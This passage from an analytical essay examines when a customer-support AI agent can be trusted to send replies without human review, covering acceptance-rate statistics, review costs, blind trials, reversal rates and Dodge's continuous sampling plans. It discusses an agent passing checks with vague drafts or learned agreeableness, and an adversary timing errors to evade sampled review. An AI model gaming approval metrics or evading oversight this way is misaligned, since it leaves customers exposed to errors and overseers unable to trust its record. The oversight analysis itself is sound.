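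Taneja and Weber acknowledge that pooling evidence from similar tasks would reduce the number of approvals a firm needs, though they prefer to keep the records separate. For a support team, it seems reasonable to pool messages that draw on the same data and the same policy, such as "where is my order?" and "has my order shipped?". Messages about refunds should stay separate, because they involve different rules and mistakes cost more.

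### Checking until the agent passes

A manager who wants to promote an agent will probably check its figures more than once. Suppose the agent's true acceptance rate is 93%, and the threshold is 95% in a window of 100 drafts. By luck, the agent will reach 95% in about 29% of windows. If the manager checks eight separate windows and promotes the agent the first time it passes, the chance of promotion is

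1 − (1 − 0.29)^8 ≈ 94%

Even an agent with a true rate of 90% has a 38% chance of passing at least once in eight windows. The chance is higher with a dashboard that always shows the latest 100 drafts, because the agent can pass after any new draft.

Streaks have the same weakness. The ten-run streak restarts after a correction, but there's no limit on the number of attempts. An agent that needs correcting in one run out of five will complete a streak of ten after 42 runs on average. Taneja and Weber require a streak of 59 for actions with a 5% tolerance, and calculate that an agent with a failure rate of exactly 5% would need an average of 392 approvals to complete it. They present this as a burden of their rule, but it also means that an agent at the limit will eventually be promoted if the firm keeps counting, so the 95% confidence applies only to a single attempt. Longer streaks do slow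 bad agents down, since one that fails 10% of the time would need about 5,000 approvals on average to complete the streak of 59.

Testing many kinds of message also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If 20 kinds each had an error rate exactly at the firm's limit and each got one test at 95% confidence, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

The simplest remedy is to decide the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. If the retailer plans eight checks and wants at most a 5% chance of a wrong promotion across all of them, it can allow 0.625% for each. To show an error rate below 1%, it then needs 505 clean drafts at a check instead of 299. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a more flexible method, an upper bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that hasn't come up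 before. A firm may want to know this chance once it has fixed the failures it has seen. This bound stays valid however often the tester looks at it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound falls below the firm's limit.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, apply a strict version of this approach to choosing a release rule. In their setup, one AI component writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first can revise the answer and try again. The firm chooses the passing score and the number of attempts. Allowing more attempts lets more answers pass, but Cho and Sun prove that it guarantees nothing about the quality of those answers. Similarly, extra windows help an agent pass without making it better.

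The method therefore has human experts judge a sample of the answers that each candidate rule would release. It approves a rule only if an exact test shows that the rule's error rate is below the firm's tolerance, and the test is stricter when there are more candidate rules. In a case study on questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts judged more answers. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores, either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

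This is good evidence that a threshold can be reliable if a firm tests it properly. But even with the most expert judgments, people still had to handle three quarters of the questions. The guarantee also depends on the experts' judgments being right, so approvals from hurried support staff wouldn't be enough.

### When people are rewarded for the rate

Suppose the retailer's support lead gets a bonus if the acceptance rate reaches 95% by December. The lead could improve the agent, but could reach the target faster by telling reviewers to leave a draft alone unless it's wrong, counting light edits as acceptances, or sending refund disputes to another team.

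Developers can also reach the threshold without improving the agent's drafts. If they stop it from drafting refund replies, the average in the earlier example rises from 95% to 98%. That does no harm as long as the agent also leaves refunds alone after promotion. Making the drafts vaguer is more worrying. A reviewer would find nothing to correct in "Thanks for getting in touch, we're looking into this for you", but it doesn't answer the question. Training the agent on reviewers' approvals may also teach it to be agreeable, since reviewers can approve inaccurate drafts.

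Pressure can raise the rate even if nobody cheats. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on review as an inequality: the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. At two minutes each, the retailer's 1,900 opened drafts need 63 hours of review. If staff have 40 hours, they can review about 63% of the drafts properly, or all of them in a hurry. Either way they catch fewer errors, and the firm doesn't see the ones they miss.

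*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The examiners are short of time and not necessarily chasing a target, but a support manager looking at their figures would see a rising acceptance rate.

Rewarding corrections instead would create the opposite problem, because reviewers could change drafts that were already right. It's probably better not to reward staff for either accepting or correcting drafts. The firm should also set the threshold, the kind of message and the number of drafts before anyone sees the results, and leave the decision to someone who gains nothing from the agent's promotion.

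### When review is worth its cost

Even a perfectly measured error rate doesn't settle whether to keep the reviewer, because that also depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let L be the average loss from an error that goes out, and r the cost of reviewing one draft. Without review, the expected loss per draft is e × L. With review, the firm pays r and still suffers the errors that reviewers miss, so the expected cost is r + e × (1 − s) × L. Review is therefore worth its cost when

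e × s × L > r

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. The rule uses the error rate that remains after review, including any mistakes reviewers introduce. Under this rule, a single confidence threshold is generally wrong for fields whose errors do different amounts of harm. The same applies to a single promotion threshold for all of the retailer's mail.

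Suppose 5% of drafts contain a material error, each error costs a retailer $50, and reviewing a draft costs $0.50. Without review, the retailer loses an average of $2.50 per draft.

| Catch rate | Loss prevented per draft | Total cost per draft with review | Compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.50 cheaper |
| One third | $0.83 | $2.17 | $0.33 cheaper |
| 13.6% | $0.34 | $2.66 | $0.16 dearer |

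At these prices, review is not worth its cost if reviewers catch fewer than 20% of errors. Inattentive review therefore gives little reason to keep the reviewer, and an agent's clean record under it is weak evidence for promoting the agent. A manager choosing only between keeping such review and dropping it could reasonably drop it and save 16 cents a draft. Getting reviewers to catch 80% of errors would save $1.66 a draft, about ten times as much. At a labour cost of $20 an hour, a check that catches 80% of errors would cost less than no review even if it took nearly six minutes.

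Fitkin's rule is to require approval where reversing a wrong action costs more than waiting for a person. It's a useful first filter, but it leaves out how often the agent is wrong and how often the person would notice. If the retailer's agent made an error in one draft in 1,000, reviewers caught a third of those errors, and each error cost $50 to reverse, a $0.50 review would prevent less than two cents of losses on average.

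The retailer should use its best estimate of e, not the upper bound. After ten clean runs the bound is 25.9%, and at a catch rate of one third the formula would justify paying $4.32 for each review, even though the agent may be nearly perfect. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later cost calculations. It recommends combining the data with whatever else is known, such as the agent's record on similar messages, and accounting for the full range of uncertainty in the decision.

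The cost rule also treats errors as separate events. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a term for errors that spread because later actions build on earlier unreviewed ones, as they might at a firm whose agent learns from past replies. In the paper's example, where the harm from one unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, adding this term changes the best choice from reviewing nothing to reviewing about a fifth of actions. That calculation assumes that review removes all the harm, so the case for review is weaker if the reviewer is inattentive.

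A short check can save time even when a full check would not. Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers counted looking up one figure as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. Almost every review checked all the figures or none, but with a single lookup the reviewers caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have found. At an error rate of 2%, a full check would take 27 minutes and save 12, while one well-chosen lookup would take three minutes and save nearly four. The 32% comes from only 25 faulty briefs and from AI reviewers, so it may not hold for people. Still, a retailer without time for a full review could have staff compare just the refund amount with the order.

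The firm can also make drafts quicker to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of checking may limit the use of AI in regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. A tool pays for itself even if staff review every output, provided that checking the output is much quicker than producing it. The retailer could show the order beside the draft so that reviewers don't have to open another window.

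Animal-health authorities compare inspection methods this way. Meletis and colleagues describe the total cost of a surveillance programme as the cost of the checks plus the expected cost of what they miss. They mention that researchers have used this total to compare visual with traditional meat inspection for tuberculosis in Danish pork.

### Rare errors that cost a lot

The $50 in the cost rule is an average, and most errors at the retailer probably cost less. But suppose one draft in 5,000 gives a customer another customer's home address, and each such error costs the firm an average of $50,000 in compensation, legal fees and lost business. Averaged over all drafts, these errors would cost $10 per draft, four times as much as all the errors in the earlier example. They would add only 0.02 percentage points to the error rate, too little to visibly change the acceptance or correction rate.

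A trial is also unlikely to include such an error, since there is a 94% chance that 300 drafts will contain none. To show with 95% confidence that the error happens less than once in 5,000 drafts, the retailer would need about 15,000 drafts without one, or nearly eight months of mail at its current volume. If reviewers caught only a third of these errors, the retailer would need 45,000 drafts and nearly two years, by which time the vendor would probably have replaced the model.

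The agent's confidence scores can't make up for the small sample. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that no method can detect whether such scores are badly calibrated when a sample would contain less than about one error on average. The 300 drafts would contain an average of 0.06 address errors.

An agent's record after promotion can be misleading for the same reason that its trial was. Even at an error rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unreviewed messages will contain five errors on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one, as Taneja and Weber calculate. The retailer will hardly notice if all five are wrong opening hours, but the error rate doesn't show whether one of them will be a stranger's address.

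Under the cost rule, review is worthwhile for this error even if reviewers catch only a third of cases, since they would prevent $3.33 of losses per draft for $0.50. Software that compares every address in a reply with the customer's own record would catch more cases for less money, without the fatigue that reviewers develop when checking for an error that almost never happens.

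## Evidence that does not depend on the approving reviewer

Once an agent answers order-status questions alone, the retailer no longer has an acceptance rate or edit distance for those replies. If the retailer only then starts counting complaints, and 1% of replies lead to one, the manager can't tell whether that is worse than before. The retailer needs to start using other measures before it lets the agent send replies alone, and run them long enough to know what is normal.

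### Silent trials and blind grading

In a silent trial, staff write their replies without seeing the agent's drafts, so a draft can't influence the reply and nobody can approve it unread. Graders then score the draft and the reply blind, without knowing who wrote which, because people may judge a text partly by its source. Hu and colleagues summarise a urology study by Robinson and colleagues in which volunteers preferred chatbot answers to a urologist's, but answers labelled as human scored higher for empathy than answers labelled as a chatbot's.

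*Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used this design at a New York health system in autumn 2023. Epic's software was writing drafts with GPT-4, but staff couldn't see them yet. Sixteen primary care physicians rated a mix of these drafts and the replies staff had sent.

| | AI drafts (175 ratings) | Staff replies (169 ratings) |
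|---|---|---|
| Information quality, out of 5 | 3.53 | 3.41 |
| Communication style, out of 5 | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Better than starting from a blank page | 69% | 65% |

Only the difference in communication style was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the drafts were as good as the staff replies in other respects. With this many ratings, the four-point gap in the last row is compatible with the drafts being anywhere from about six points worse to about 14 points better.

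The staff replies provide a baseline for the 69%, which looks poor on its own. Physicians thought that about a third of the replies their colleagues had sent were no better than a blank page. A firm that grades only the agent's drafts has no such baseline and may hold the agent to a standard that its staff don't meet.

These ratings are much more favourable than the use rates of 12% to 20% in most live clinics. The two figures measure different things, because a draft can be better than a blank page and still not save a doctor any time. The 16 raters also volunteered from a mailing list of 1,189 addresses, and may have liked AI more than their colleagues did.

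The choice of messages probably raised the drafts' ratings too. Small and colleagues excluded 199 of the 576 messages they reviewed because raters would have needed outside information, such as a lab result, to judge the reply. A fluent draft is most likely to get a fact wrong when answering messages like these. The retailer should keep such messages in its trial and show graders the customer's order.

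The physicians barely agreed with one another. Their agreement scores, where 1 would be perfect, were 0.11 for information quality and 0.01 for whether a reply was better than a blank page. The retailer would do better to ask its graders a narrower question, such as whether the reply contains a material error, as defined by written criteria.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to a 2026 agent, but the design is still useful whichever model writes the drafts.

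Suppose staff at the retailer answer 400 messages without seeing the agent's drafts. Graders read all 800 texts in random order, with the signatures removed, and find material errors in 12 drafts and eight staff replies. The agent's error rate is 3% and the staff's is 2%. With samples this size, the agent's true error rate could be anywhere from about three percentage points higher than the staff's to one point lower, so the manager can't yet claim that the agent matches the staff. But the manager can now estimate how often the agent would make material errors without a reviewer, which four weeks of approvals couldn't show. Graders can miss errors too, so the retailer should plant a few known errors in the texts to check how many they catch.

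A silent trial tests only the agent's first reply well. After that, the customer is responding to what the staff member wrote, and nobody finds out how she would have responded to the agent. Small and colleagues used only the first message in each conversation. The retailer can continue a version of the trial after promotion by sending a random 5% of messages to staff, who answer them without seeing a draft.

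### What happens after a message goes out

The retailer can also count reopened cases, complaints and reversals, where staff later change a decision such as a refused refund. Approving every draft unread can't improve these figures. They exist before and after promotion, so the retailer can compare the two periods directly.

They miss most of the errors that customers don't notice or don't bother to report. Let n be the number of messages sent, e the share with a material error and k the chance that somebody reports an error. Then:

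reported errors = n × e × k

If the retailer sends 2,000 messages and 2.5% contain a material error, 50 messages are wrong. If customers report one in five of these, the retailer learns of ten. The chance of a report also depends on the kind of error. A customer who gets $40 instead of $400 will write back the same day, but one who is overpaid may keep quiet. A customer who never learns that she could have returned a faulty kettle won't know to complain.

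Satisfaction surveys aren't enough to show whether an agent's messages are correct. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which laypeople's satisfaction with replies to patients didn't always match clinicians' ratings of the information in them. Someone who knows the right answer still has to read some of the messages.

Reports also arrive late. If the agent starts telling customers on November 1 that they have 60 days to return a jacket, when they really have 30, the first refused returns will come in December, so November's complaints won't show the error.

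Because of this delay, the firm should match each report to the month the message went out. Suppose the retailer sends 1,000 messages in October and 2,000 in November, and in November staff reverse 20 of October's decisions. Dividing by November's messages gives a reversal rate of 1%, but the rate for October's messages is 2%. If a firm's agent sends more messages every month, dividing by the current month's volume will always make its reversal rate look too low.

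### Approvals and later reverts at a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes both approval figures and later outcomes for 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer (a pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it). By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

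The merge rate, the closest measure here to an acceptance rate, fell only from 91% to 85%, so it reflected little of the change in how pull requests were reviewed. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while about half continued to receive an approval with no comment. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

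He and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after merging. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, though it should have risen if weaker review had let in much more bad code. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

This is some reassurance that quality didn't collapse, which is all He and colleagues claim. The revert rate has the same problem as the retailer's reversals in November, because the number of pull requests was growing quickly. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs, so the share of pull requests reverted fell even though developers were undoing more changes. The company also decided which changes to label as AI-written, and it may have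 labelled safer ones more often. Reverts and quick fixes don't include defects nobody has found yet, or code that works but will be hard to maintain.

Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a general trend towards less human review as signs of AI automation increase, so the decline in review isn't unique to this company. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, though the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor.

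Errors in support messages are harder to find after sending than errors in code are after merging. Colleagues keep running and reading merged code, so they have many chances to notice a fault, but usually only the customer rereads a support email.

### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic compared harm in real Claude Code sessions where users approved actions themselves with harm in sessions where its automatic classifier checked them. The sessions took place in May and June 2026 and came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic included only sessions that its safety system had already flagged for review.

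A model then scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

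This is more relevant to promotion than an approval rate because it measures what the agent did rather than what users thought of it. It also fits Anthropic's controlled study, in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But Anthropic didn't assign sessions to the two groups at random, so users who chose automatic checking may have been more experienced or may have given the agent safer work. The model that graded the sessions could also have made mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't report checking its scores against human ones.

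Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety system flags each kind of session. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. Serious unrequested harm would then have turned up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

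Even if the gap is real, it supports replacing a tired reviewer with a good automatic check, not simply turning review off, which would leave a retailer with no check at all.

To avoid comparing self-selected groups, the retailer could have software send a random half of the order-status replies automatically for a few weeks and give the other half to reviewers. Graders who didn't know which messages had been reviewed would then read them as customers received them. If the error rates were 2% without review and 1% with it, the retailer would need to grade about 2,300 messages from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That's a lot of reading, but it would measure how review affects the error rate for this kind of message.

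### Checking a sample after promotion

Promotion doesn't have to mean that people stop reading the agent's messages altogether. Factories faced a similar choice between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing, and in 1943 Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published a plan that moves between full and partial inspection. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it as a method for goods coming off a production belt:

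1. Inspect every item until a set number in a row have no defect.
2. Then inspect only a fraction of the items. As soon as one of them is defective, go back to step 1.

The same plan can set both when the agent may start sending messages on its own and when it must stop. Suppose the retailer reviews every draft until 100 in a row contain no material error. The agent then sends messages on its own, but software picks one in ten at random and holds it for a reviewer. If the reviewer finds a material error, she corrects it, and every draft needs approval again until another 100 in a row contain none.

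Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives Dodge's formulas. Let e be the agent's error rate, m the number of clean drafts required and g the fraction checked afterwards. In the long run:

share of messages checked = g ÷ (g + (1 − g) × (1 − e)^m)

share of messages that go out with an error = e × (1 − share checked)

With m = 100 and g = 10%, the plan gives these results:

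| Agent's error rate | Messages checked | Messages that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.90% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

Customers receive the most errors when the agent's error rate is about 2%. A worse agent rarely gets through 100 drafts without an error, so people review most of its work. Whatever the agent's error rate, the long-run share of messages with an error stays below about 1.1%. Quality engineers call this ceiling the average outgoing quality limit.

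Newlin's advice for Viktor's customers has the same structure, with 20 clean runs followed by checks on one run in five. Newlin doesn't calculate a ceiling, but it is about 3.4% under Dodge's formulas.

The ceiling holds only if reviewers find and fix every error in the messages they check, which may not happen in a support team. *Development, evaluation, and selection of a dodge continuous sampling plan* considers the case where the correction step is imperfect. If the retailer's reviewers catch only a third of errors, an agent with a 5% error rate will pass the 100-draft test much more often, and 4.4% of its messages will go out with an error instead of 0.25%. Dodge's plan therefore still needs attentive reviewers, but it gives them fewer messages to read once the agent is doing well, which should make it easier to stay attentive.

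Dodge also assumed that the error rate stays constant. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that the plan guarantees a different ceiling without this assumption, which is 8.2% for the retailer's plan. Hryniewicz cites a 1965 result that this ceiling is what an all-knowing "evil demon" could achieve by trying to outsmart the inspector. The demon would write 100 perfect drafts to get through step 1, then make every message wrong. A one-in-ten check takes ten messages on average to find the first error, so an average of nine bad messages go out for every 110 written. A real agent's errors won't be timed that badly, but a vendor could cause a milder version of the same effect by replacing the model the day after promotion.

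Quality can also be poor in some weeks even when the long-run average is good. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, warns that quality can be "highly variable and spotty" even when a sampling plan meets its guarantee about the average. He also reports that the US Census Bureau was already using a related plan in office work, to control errors in coding and punch-card work.

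### When a message cannot be recalled

With a 1% error rate, the retailer's plan would alternate between full review of about 173 drafts and sampled review of about 1,000 messages. Those 1,000 messages would contain ten errors on average. The reviewer would find one, and the other nine would already have reached customers. A factory that finds a defect can often inspect recent items before they ship, but the retailer can only look through what the agent has sent and write to the customers affected.

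The reviewer can check the sampled messages before or after they go out. Checking them afterwards keeps replies fast, but all ten errors reach customers. Checking them first prevents one of the errors but makes a tenth of customers wait.

Reviewing a sample of messages is a slow way to detect a sudden change. Suppose a model update raises the agent's error rate from 1% to 10%. With a 10% sample, each message then has a 1% chance of being both faulty and reviewed, so reviewers will find the first error after 100 messages on average. To have a 95% chance of finding one, they need the agent to send 298 messages, which takes about three working days at the retailer and will include around 30 errors. If they reviewed half the messages, 59 would be enough. The retailer should therefore return to full review whenever the vendor changes the model, without waiting for reviewers to find an error in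 the sample.

A short delay before sending would let the retailer check messages the way a factory checks goods. In one variant that Hryniewicz describes, inspectors divide production into segments and check one random item from each. If that item is defective, they check the rest of the segment. The retailer could hold replies in batches of ten and release each batch once a reviewer has passed one random message from it. At 100 messages a day, most customers would wait less than an hour. This works best when errors come in clusters, for example because a policy page changed that morning.

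Returning to full review after every error can be disruptive, and Hryniewicz calls this the weakest point of Dodge's plan. In a later version, Dodge and Torrey had inspectors keep sampling after a first defect and return to full inspection only if they found another soon afterwards. *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling*, an industrial standard, includes both versions. The retailer could use the looser rule for a wrong delivery estimate and the strict one for a wrong refund. Sampling is the wrong safeguard against errors the retailer could never put right, such as disclosing a customer's address, because full review would resume only after at least one had occurred.

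Some software already reduces an agent's autonomy without waiting for a person to find a mistake. In Claude Code's automatic mode, if a classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

Every version of the plan needs people who can resume full review at short notice. At a 1% error rate, the retailer would return to full review about once every 12 working days, for nearly two days at a time. If the rate rose to 5%, full review would last almost seven weeks on average. A firm that cut its support staff when it let the agent send messages on its own may have nobody left to review the drafts.
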